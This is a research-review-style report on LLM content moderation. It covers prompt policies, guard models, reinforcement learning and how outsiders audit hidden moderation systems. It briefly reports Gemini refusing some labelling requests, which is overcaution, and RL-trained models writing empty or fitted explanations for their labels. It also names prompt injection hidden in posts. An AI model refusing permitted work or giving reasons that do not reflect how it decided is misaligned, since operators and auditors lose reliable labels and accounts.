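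Adding the text of the rules did not help Jev when the prompt already contained decided posts. Mazzoni and Failla gave it the five decided posts, limited its options to the rules those posts had broken plus "no rules broken", and then added the text of those rules. The score went from 72.5 to 71.1 in the large communities, from 58.3 to 58.2 on the full Reddit set, and from 50.9 to 50.8 on the Facebook policies. Jev did slightly better on the Facebook test, at 52.5, when the researchers replaced the policies' names with arbitrary codes. It was matching new posts to the decided ones, and the written rules hardly mattered once those posts were in the prompt.

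Using past decisions as examples is convenient until the rule changes, because those decisions still follow the old rule. Lu and colleagues' system for Xiaohongshu moderates content by comparing it with a library of past cases. When a rule is revised, they search the library for cases the revision might affect and have moderators relabel them. Without this step, the prompt contains a new rule alongside examples that contradict it. Majumdar and colleagues leave the effect of policy changes as an open question, and Mazzoni and Failla kept the rules the same throughout.

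The two studies seem to disagree about whether it helps to show a model examples similar to the post under review. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced typical examples of each label with those closest to the post, the average share of harmless random posts that models flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. On a text version of the same Bluesky data, similar examples raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. The way the examples were selected may explain the difference. Majumdar and colleagues always supplied ten examples of every violation, so even a harmless post came with violations that resembled it, while Jev's five nearest examples could all be harmless. Jev's examples were also labeled by the same people who had set the correct answers, whereas Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's own labels.

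### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Some rules are hard to apply because the meaning of a word depends on who uses it. Members of a community sometimes use a slur aimed at them with pride or affection, which linguists call reclamation. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether models can tell this use from abuse. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post, and for about 59% of the posts, a majority of them judged the use reclaimed.

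Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard). They used Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that is being retired, as a baseline. None of the eight models is newer than 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation. The audit has five layers, covering the models' documented policies, their labels, their explanations, the differences between the three slurs, and the effect of supplying definitions in the prompt.

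LlamaGuard 3's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics, so it should not include reclaimed slurs. But the model put both reclaimed and derogatory posts in that category, and flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether the policy allows reclaimed slurs.

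Agreement between the models' labels and the community majority was poor, with Cohen's kappa between -0.10 and 0.30. A program that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. Agreement was best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, where nearly every model did worse than chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, which Chance and Chang counted as "derogatory". Its developers built it to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, so part of its failure comes from using it for a different question.

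A prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use produced higher F1 than a plain prompt for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, and lower F1 for Llama 3 and WildChat. The fuller prompt also addressed the model as an expert in sociolinguistics rather than a content moderation assistant, and told it to assume, as the human annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the models the same question as the annotators.

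The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. Words from the new prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became some of the most characteristic terms in the models' reasons. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the fuller prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. The models phrased either verdict in the language of the definition, so a moderator reading an explanation could easily conclude that the model had applied the definition, even when the label was wrong.

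Chance and Chang ran a simpler test on ShieldGemma, which takes a policy and a post and returns the probability of a violation. They added a statement to its hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts, as intended, but it also fell by 0.06 on derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The exception therefore worked partly like a higher threshold, which reduces flags of every kind. A higher threshold improves F1 on a set where most posts are reclaimed and the model had been flagging too many of them, but it also lets more real abuse through.

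An exception for members of a community depends on who wrote the post, and the posts came without that information. The annotators assumed the writers were members. Better wording might help somewhat, and current models may well do better than these, but a platform that wanted to apply the exception would still have to infer membership from the account or the conversation, or send the post to someone who knows the community.

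### What competes with the instruction

When a change in the rule should change a label but doesn't, the model's earlier training has outweighed the text in the prompt. General training teaches a model to associate certain words with certain verdicts, and those associations remain when an operator writes an unusual rule. Training a classifier under a single policy can strengthen them. *SingGuard* (2026) describes how such classifiers learn to link surface patterns in the content to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change their judgement.

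Safety training adds limits that the operator did not choose, as in Anthropic's warning about adult websites. A model may also refuse to label a post. In the Bluesky experiments, Gemini refused 0.1–0.2% of requests in some setups and up to 0.7% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, while none of the open models refused. Refusals are rare, but they are most common on posts where a label is most likely to matter, so an operator needs another way to handle the posts a model refuses to label.

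Fine-tuning on a fixed set of decisions can have a much larger effect. Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was built from. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in their place. Scout reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard 4 is also smaller, which may account for part of the gap.

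Chance and Chang conclude that an operator can steer only systems that take their policy from the prompt. The rise from 0.14 to 0.24 suggests a weaker conclusion, at least for the newer Llama Guard. Although its categories come from training, a new policy moved its labels in the right direction, but not enough to match a general model with no moderation training.

### Models trained to read a policy

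Like CoPE, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models apply whatever policy the operator supplies. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), they reason from it in writing before they label the content. By contrast, the model in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) learned a 14-category policy during training and receives no policy text when it labels a conversation.

ShieldGemma falls between models that take their policy from the prompt and models trained on fixed categories. Chance and Chang put it in the first group because it scores content against a written definition. Chakrabarti and colleagues list it among models with predefined policies, and *SafePyramid* (2026) groups it with models trained on fixed categories. Both descriptions are fair, since its prompt can include a policy but its training covered a small set of harms. An operator has to test such a model with a new rule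 to find out whether it will follow it.

Models built to read policies have had mixed results. On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and the general model GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. *Shieldstral* (2026), on a small model from Mistral, reports an F1 of 0.611 on categories that the model had not met in training, and 0.913 for the finished version after further training. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral the Bluesky policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts and its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for Mistral's general model. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, both models scored 0.91. Shieldstral flagged too many harmless posts, a weakness that a test set full of violations would hardly reveal.

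Meta's researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on their own policies. In this method the model produces several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Liu and colleagues measured each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model labels the baker's reply four times under the new exception, and three answers correctly say "permitted" while the fourth says "spam". If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is about 0.58 for each correct answer and about −1.73 for the wrong one, so training pushes the model away from "spam". If all four answers earned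 the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that post.

On three of Meta's own moderation tasks, training on a few hundred expert-labelled examples often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce given answers. Liu and colleagues then kept only the posts on which the untrained model gave inconsistent answers. On one task, training on 61 such posts gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. This fits the arithmetic above, since posts that always get the same answer teach the model little. A platform that needs months to collect a few thousand expert labels would save considerable time.

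Rewarding only the final label shortened the models' explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became empty phrases followed by a verdict. The researchers added rewards for explanations of a suitable length and for reasoning that another model or a person judged consistent with the policy. On one task, adding these two rewards to the existing ones for correct labels and formatting raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, though the margins of error overlap.

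These experiments kept the policy in the prompt throughout but did not test what happens when it changes. A model that has memorised how Meta's experts decide cases earns the same reward for its labels as one that applies the policy text. To tell the two apart, training needs examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed Contradictory Example Training to teach models to interpret a policy rather than memorise it. For SingGuard, the rules are edited and the correct label is worked out again for each version.

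Song and colleagues put the comparison directly into the training objective. For each image they pair a policy that blocks it with one that permits it, and add this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy))

Each score measures how strongly the model favors the label "violating", and m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score and receives a penalty of m. The penalty is zero only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m.

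Together with an earlier round of training on shuffled policies, this raised the Policy Shift Score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.8 to 72.1, compared with 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored 73.8 on familiar policies and 70.4 on policies that were not in its training data, although its accuracy fell from 86% to 70% on the new ones. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 79.0 on familiar policies but only 50.5 on new ones.

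## Hidden instructions: what labels alone can and cannot reveal

In the experiments so far, the researchers could read the whole prompt. People outside a platform have to infer the instructions from the results, and those instructions usually have more than one author.

### Layers of instruction

The text that reaches a model can come from three parties. The company that developed the model sets ground rules through training and its own text. The platform adds a system prompt containing its policy, and each request adds a post. Developers train their models to favour the developer's instructions over the platform's, and the platform's over those in the request, when they conflict. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call this arrangement a "prompt stack" in *Prompt Governance?* and note that the parties who write it cannot fully see each other's constraints. A platform that runs a downloaded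 model on its own machines writes all the text itself.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters if information appears in the system prompt or in the user's message. They used six commercial models from 2024 and 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian" or "union leader", mostly from categories that EU data protection law specially protects. There were five prompt designs. One left out the user's identity, two stated it in either the system prompt or the user's message, and two hinted at it through tastes and habits in either place.

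In one experiment, the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of reader. A separate program scored how negative each text was. For every group described, the researchers measured the gap between its most and least negative descriptions across readers, then averaged the gaps. The table shows how much larger the average gap was when the system prompt stated the reader's identity than when the user's message did.

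| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.062 |
| Larger model | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest difference. When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the reader stated the same identity in a message, it described centrists as people who value pragmatism over ideological purity.

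In the other experiment, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings differed more from those given with no identity when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the message.

However, the prompts differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. Some of the effect may come from that extra instruction. The tasks were also descriptions and rankings, which are fairly different from labelling posts.

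Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same rules in each place. The study used five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and simple rules such as word counts and required words. With 160 rules, placement helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. The layer does matter, but an operator has to test its own model to find out whether the effect is good or bad.

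### An instruction is not a guarantee

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a prompt stack to moderation in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. They argue that a policy supplied as a prompt cannot fully govern a model, however well the platform words it, because the policy is one instruction in a hierarchy whose higher layers may conflict with it. Users can also hide instructions inside a post, an attack called prompt injection. A platform therefore has to test what the prompt does, and even good test results don't give users a way to appeal or a say in the rules. They conclude that LLMs should only assist people who make moderation decisions, and warn that communities may start rewording their rules to suit the model.

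This is a position paper without experiments, and its technical claim rests largely on *Prompt Governance?*, a review of 287 papers on system-level instructions. The papers contradict each other. Some found that stating values explicitly made unsafe answers rarer, while others found that models followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. The review's search covered 2022 to 2025, so much of this evidence concerns older models. Eliav's results suggest that the problem persists. Once the list reached 80 rules, none of the five models produced an answer that followed all of them. A moderation policy may be easier to follow, since usually only a few of its clauses apply to any one post.

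No moderation system offers a guarantee, even one staffed by people, so the argument is a weak objection to using LLMs at all. It is a stronger objection to treating a published prompt as proof of how posts are handled. Outsiders cannot infer the system's labels from the operator's instructions, or the instructions from the labels.

### Different settings, same outcome

One can write what happens to a post as

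outcome = F(post, context; weights, system prompt, policy text, threshold, later checks)

The policy text is listed separately because an operator can change it without changing the rest of the system prompt. An outside researcher chooses the post, controls some of the context, and sees the outcome, which is often only an enforcement action with no label attached. The researcher cannot see the settings after the semicolon.

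Many combinations of those settings produce the same outcome. The baker's reply from the first section had an average score of 0.79, so the forum would remove it from a new account if the threshold were 0.7. The forum would also remove it if the threshold were 0.8 and a stricter sentence in the policy raised the score to 0.9. Or the model might have permitted the reply and a hand-written check removed it because of the link. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit several explanations. More test posts can separate some of these explanations, but not all. For example, if rewording the prompt raised every score by 0.1, lowering the threshold by 0.1 would have the same effect on every possible post.

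Real prompts do behave somewhat like thresholds, according to Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering helpfully. They then separated two quantities:

discriminability = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

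criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Discriminability measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower criterion means the model refuses both kinds more readily.

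The average criterion was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Discriminability changed less, and not consistently. If it stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, this shift raises correct refusals from 74% to 82% and wrongful ones from 4% to about 7%. An operator could get the same result by lowering a threshold without changing the prompt. Refusing a request is a different task from labelling a post, and the three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only about 30 requests each. Still, an outsider who sees a platform flag more posts of every kind has little basis for saying whether someone edited the policy or moved the threshold.

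Access to the parts would help auditors, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and so cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The paper distinguishes two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access covers things like code, documentation and deployment details. The system prompt, the threshold and the hand-written checks are mostly outside-the-box. An auditor with all the weights but no prompt would still be missing most of what the platform itself decided, and so would an auditor with code released without its prompts, as with X.

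### Rare rules and random tests

Suppose the baking forum uses one of two system prompts. They are identical, except that one of them adds: "Label any post that links to our rival's forum as spam." Suppose also that the extra sentence affects no other posts, and that 1 post in 1,000 contains such a link. An auditor who wants to know which prompt is in use tests 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The chance that none of them contains the link is

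(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

So more than a third of such audits would get identical labels from the two prompts. An audit would need about 3,000 posts to reduce that chance to 5%.

Finding one such post may not be enough. If a model changes about 2% of its labels when it runs again, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 labels that could easily have been different. A single link labelled "spam" would be hard to distinguish from those, so the auditor needs several posts of the same kind to see a pattern.

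A related calculation shows how much a clean result proves. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 random posts that the rules permit and finds that the platform has flagged none of them. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, a clean run of n posts has a probability of (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 posts, p is about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. On a platform with a million permitted posts a day, 0.3% is 3,000 wrongly flagged posts.

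The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, that the posts are a random sample of what people write, and that the system stays the same throughout. A thousand variations on one sentence provide much less evidence than a thousand different posts. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

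A cleverer choice of posts does not always help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this formally in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They consider every model the platform might be using that agrees with the answers the auditor has already received:

H(h, S) = all models h′ in H such that h′(x) = h(x) for every post x in S

Here H is the set of models the platform could use, h is the model that answered the auditor, and S is the set of tested posts. The auditor wants the models in H that match h on S to agree closely on the quantity being audited, such as the difference in removal rates between two groups. The paper proves that if H contains every possible way of labelling posts, no strategy narrows their disagreement better than random sampling, even one that picks each new post based on earlier answers. This is because the answer for one post then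 gives no information about the answer for any other.

An LLM with an editable prompt comes close to this worst case in principle, because the operator can write any exception it likes. In practice, people write exceptions about recognisable things, which are easier for an auditor to test. Someone who suspects the rule about the rival forum could submit ten posts with the link and ten otherwise identical posts with a different link, and would probably have an answer the same day. The arithmetic above applies to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Auditors can get that lead from user complaints, which may be more useful than a large random sample when the rule is rare.

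### Systems that change

An operator can edit a prompt in minutes without telling anyone. Suppose an auditor sends a forum the same number of posts each day for a month. Halfway through, the forum tightens the policy in its prompt, and the share of posts it flags rises from 2% to 10%. The auditor's overall figure is 6%, which is wrong for both versions of the prompt. Splitting the results by date would reveal the jump, but a new model version or a lower threshold could also have caused it.

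Auditors who obtain a prompt need the version that was active when the platform labelled the post they are checking. To identify it, they need the kind of change record that Palla and colleagues recommend. Developers of general-purpose models who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to give evaluators the system prompt, but Neumann, Sargeant and Singh found no requirement in the code to keep a version history or to repeat the evaluation after an edit.

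A platform can also wait for an audit to end and then change its system. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposed a standard for this case, called manipulation-proofness. It assumes that the platform may switch models after the audit, but that the new model must give the same answers as the old one on every audited post, because the auditor could send those posts again. An audit is manipulation-proof if the unfairness of any such new model would be close to what the audit measured.

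The proof by Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues concerns this standard and shows a serious limit on audits of flexible systems. A random sample can give a good estimate of how the current system treats two groups on average. But if the platform's next model could be anything that fits the tested posts, the sample puts no limit on how that model treats the rest. A moderation platform could do this with a few lines of code that return the old labels for audited posts and send everything else to a new prompt. The proof is not evidence that any platform has done so.

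### Platforms that recognise the auditor

Regulators usually announce an audit in advance, and a platform can often tell an auditor's queries from ordinary traffic, so it could answer them differently. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the example of a platform that deploys a lenient moderation model during the audit and returns to a stricter, possibly biased one afterward.

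Very few false answers may be enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number for an audit that compares how often two groups get a particular label:

false answers needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose an auditor submits 400 posts, 200 from each group, and accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The platform's real system flags 24 posts (12%) from one group and 12 (6%) from the other, a 6-point gap that would fail the audit. If the platform reports two of the 24 flagged posts as permitted, the gap falls to 5 points and the platform passes.

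The auditor could include some posts whose labels for ordinary users it already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these posts canaries, and a false answer on any of them exposes the platform. But if the platform gives two false answers among 400, an auditor using 20 canaries that the platform cannot recognise would catch it less than 10% of the time, and one using 100 would catch it about 39% of the time. Their remedy is to make the platform label a much larger set of posts without knowing which ones will count in the audit.

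An auditor may also know roughly what honest answers should look like, for example from a collection of posts with agreed labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) prove that this knowledge does not protect the auditor if the platform has it too, because the platform can then choose answers that look fair and match what the auditor expects. A public test set is therefore a poor way to catch deception, even if it measures accuracy well.

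*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other ways to mislead an auditor, including presenting a biased sample of decisions as evidence of fairness and giving respectable explanations for unfair decisions. An LLM can produce such explanations without anyone intending to deceive, as with the models at Meta that learned to write reasons to fit their labels.

Most of this literature is mathematics and simulation, but a few cases come from real platforms. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements, which Japanese regulators were using to look for scams. According to the report, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did. Separately, Facebook's recommendation algorithm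 changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. Whatever the reason, the change made the study's results hard to interpret.

Giving auditors special answers is riskier for a platform when they have a second source of evidence. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who relies only on an interface supplied by the platform cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. Comparing the interface's answers with what ordinary users see can reveal discrepancies. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found such discrepancies between TikTok's data service for researchers and its public site.

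The paper also simulates such a comparison with a model that predicts people's incomes. The simulated platform changed 32% of its negative answers about women to positive ones. Cross-checking 127 of the 750 queries was enough to detect this 70% of the time. The test allows for some mismatches between the two sources even when the platform is honest. An audit of an LLM would need that allowance because the same post can get different labels on two runs. The test works only if the platform cannot recognise the auditor on the public site.

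### What outcomes can prove without a cause

An outsider can still show that a platform treats people unequally. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 posts from each of two groups of accounts, matched for content and account history, and the platform removes 10% of the posts from one group and 15% from the other. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3, so it is very unlikely to be chance, whatever the prompt contains. People who lost posts because of the unequal treatment have a legitimate complaint, even if nobody ever finds the sentence in the prompt or the line of code that caused it.

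*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests on similar grounds. They give concrete evidence about the system being audited, and they work on any kind of model. The paper therefore treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, because that is true only if the platform treats an auditor's queries like everyone else's.

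Outcomes alone can also show that a platform gives different results for the same post, that its labels often disagree with those of trained people, or that it removed a particular post its public rules clearly allow. They cannot settle whether anyone intended the result. A higher removal rate for one group would look the same from outside whether it came from a written instruction that singles the group out or from a tendency the model picked up in training, such as a small Claude model mistaking the word "you" for an attack.

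The cause also determines who has to fix the problem and how. A platform can delete a bad sentence or correct a hand-written check in an afternoon. If the error comes from the model's training, new wording may help only partly, as with the exception for reclaimed slurs that also let more abuse through. The platform may then have to change models or ask the developer for a better one. Casper and colleagues similarly note that black-box tests can show that a problem exists but offer little help in diagnosing it.

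Auditors also need to know what caused past labels to predict future ones. An auditor who knows that the forum's prompt contains the sentence about its rival can expect problems with every link to that rival, including links nobody has posted yet. With only a few removed links as evidence, the auditor has to guess whether the rule covers the rival's name, any competing site, or only those posts.

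## Tests through public interfaces: consistency and equal treatment

Several companies sell moderation through an interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the API and gets back a label or, more often, scores between 0 and 1 for categories such as hate and harassment. Almost anyone can register, so an outsider can test thousands of posts without publishing any of them. An auditor can test the general-purpose models behind chatbots the same way by writing a moderation prompt.

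Auditors can use these tests to check whether a service treats similar posts alike, but they have to decide which posts count as similar. The tests do not remove the limits on inferring a hidden instruction from the labels it leads to.

### The same post again

The simplest test submits the same text many times and counts how often the label changes. This measures only run-to-run consistency, so a service that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

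Repeating the test after some weeks can also reveal that the vendor has changed the model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary which runs Perspective. They ran their main experiments in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. The repeat was worthwhile because three of the five vendors did not disclose how old their model was.

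A classifier can give a post the same label every time even when that label depends heavily on chance during training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied an older kind of toxicity classifier, a small language model with fixed labels and no policy prompt. They trained it 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They discarded the five less accurate versions and kept 35 that were about equally good. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave different labels. Resubmitting a post to one version would not reveal this disagreement, because each version always gives the same post the same label.

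The 34% figure depends on the number of models compared, because adding another can only raise it. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, which is a better guide to what happens when a vendor retrains once. The texts were also hard to classify, and the publicly available reference classifier was right only 58–68% of the time on three of the four test sets. It was right 83% of the time on the fourth, but the 35 versions still conflicted on 29% of those texts. In a separate comparison, the versions disagreed even on some texts that every human annotator had labeled the same way. They conflicted on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of sexist texts.

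Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates procedural justice even when the outcome happens to be right. The analogy is imperfect, because the vendor makes the arbitrary choice once, when it trains the model, and then applies the result to everybody, so two people who post the same sentence get the same label. This is fair if fairness requires only equal treatment, but not if it also requires a reason for the treatment. No black-box test can determine which standard is right.

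### Rewordings and reversals

A paraphrase test changes the words but keeps the meaning, so the label should stay the same. The test relies on the auditor to judge correctly whether the meaning is unchanged. Altering only the spelling is safer because it is less likely to change the meaning. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) included misspellings in a set of 3,728 short test sentences. Perspective detected 98.6% of plain statements of hatred, but only 74% of hateful sentences with spaces between the letters and 68% of those with digits in place of letters. The misspelled sentences were not exact respellings of the plain ones, so the gap only approximates the effect of spelling.

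Crude classifiers can pass paraphrase tests. A program that flags every sentence naming a minority, for example, will give all the paraphrases of a sentence the same label. To detect this flaw, an auditor needs sentences that look alike but mean opposite things, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". Eleven of HateCheck's 29 tests consist of harmless sentences built to resemble hateful ones. Perspective correctly labeled 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die, and 16% of those that quote hate speech to condemn it.

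### Swapping the name of a group

To test for equal treatment, an auditor can write a sentence, make a second version that differs only in the group named, and submit both to the classifier. If the label depends on what the sentence says about people rather than on which group it names, both versions should get the same label.

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 pairs of statements, with Jewish people in version A and Christians in version B. The service flags only version A in 60 pairs and only version B in 30, and treats the two versions alike in the other 910. McNemar's test uses only the 90 pairs with different labels. If the name made no difference, those pairs should split about 45 to 45. The test statistic is

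(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

The service flagged version A 3 percentage points more often (95% margin of error just under 2 points). Chance alone would produce a split of mismatched pairs at least this uneven in about 2 of every 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002). Random variation between runs is also a poor explanation, because it would add mismatched pairs about equally in both directions.

Swapping the name can change what a sentence means, so the result does not prove that the service is biased. "Jewish people control the banks" repeats an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, and a service that flags it but not "Christians control the banks" is applying an ordinary hate-speech policy correctly. If 15 of the 60 pairs are of this kind, removing them leaves 45 against 30, the statistic falls to 3, and p rises to about 0.08. If 30 of them are, the gap disappears. An auditor therefore has to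 read the 90 pairs before publishing the result.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 1,000 pairs by filling in 20 sentence patterns, one pattern that the service handles badly could account for the whole difference. Running many tests also produces false positives. In an audit of eight groups on five services, about two of the 40 tests will fall below p = 0.05 by chance. A standard, cautious correction is to multiply p by the number of tests, which turns 0.002 into 0.08.

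The result also does not show which version the service mislabelled. Extra flags on harmless sentences silence people who talk about the group, while extra flags on hateful sentences protect the group, so an auditor should analyse the two kinds separately. An even split would not show that the service is consistent. With 45 pairs on each side, neither group does worse overall, but changing the name alone has still changed the label in 90 pairs.

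Hartmann and colleagues ran a large version of this test on five services, using 34 pairs of neutral terms, each pair naming a marginalised group and a dominant one. They compared scores instead of labels, on 25,738 sentence pairs made from templates and 9,190 from social media posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on all five services. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, and "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than terms for white people. Amazon's service showed the largest gaps, for Muslims and Jews, but these gaps disappeared in hateful sentences, where other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

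The researchers mostly used short, explicit sentences so that a swap would be less likely to change the meaning. This was harder with the social media posts. In the source collection, 85% of the posts containing one of the neutral terms for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech".

### Sets of targeted cases

Targeted test cases measure accuracy separately for each kind of content, so they can reveal weaknesses that an overall figure hides. Röttger and colleagues chose HateCheck's 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped those that caused disagreement. In December 2020, Perspective correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful sentences and 48.2% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, a rival service, correctly labelled 9% of the hateful sentences and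 87% of the harmless ones, because it labelled nearly everything harmless.

HateCheck also measures equal treatment, because many of its sentences are templates that name each of seven groups in turn. Perspective was right on about 80% of the cases for every group, which seems hard to reconcile with the gap that Hartmann and colleagues found for LGBTQIA+ terms in 2024. The model may have changed in between, but differences in test design could also explain the results. HateCheck counted labels at a cut-off of 0.5, so a higher score matters only if it crosses that line. Its accuracy figure for each group also combines hateful and harmless sentences. If a service gives higher scores to all sentences about one group, it will catch more hate against that group but also wrongly flag more harmless remarks about it, and the two effects can cancel out.

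HateCheck's makers warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. That warning matters more as a test set ages, because its sentences may end up in training data. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *HateModerate* that OpenAI's moderation service failed on 1.1% of HateCheck but on 36.5% of the test portion of their own new set. HateCheck had been public for over two years by then, and we can't tell from the score whether the service had been trained on its sentences or was just good at short, blunt ones.

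Zheng and colleagues built their set of 7,704 examples around the 41 hate-speech guidelines that Facebook published as of November 2022. Graduate students searched existing collections for sentences that broke each guideline and for harmless sentences that closely resembled them, and used GPT-3 to fill the gaps. This design comes closest to testing whether a platform follows its own policy, but the researchers tested Perspective, OpenAI's service and two open models, one of which Facebook had released, rather than the system that moderates Facebook. They did not give any of them the guidelines, so a missed violation may reflect a different policy. For example, Facebook bans advertisements for treatments that claim to change people's sexual orientation, and most of the models failed to detect them. A service designed to detect toxic language is unlikely to flag a politely worded advertisement.

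The table shows how often two services failed on the guidelines for the most severe hate speech. Perspective appears twice because the researchers tried two thresholds.

| Service | Hateful sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 62% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 31% |

An auditor could cite the first row as evidence that Perspective censors, or the second as evidence that it is negligent. The 65% is also not an estimate of the false-positive rate on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose harmless sentences that resembled hateful ones.

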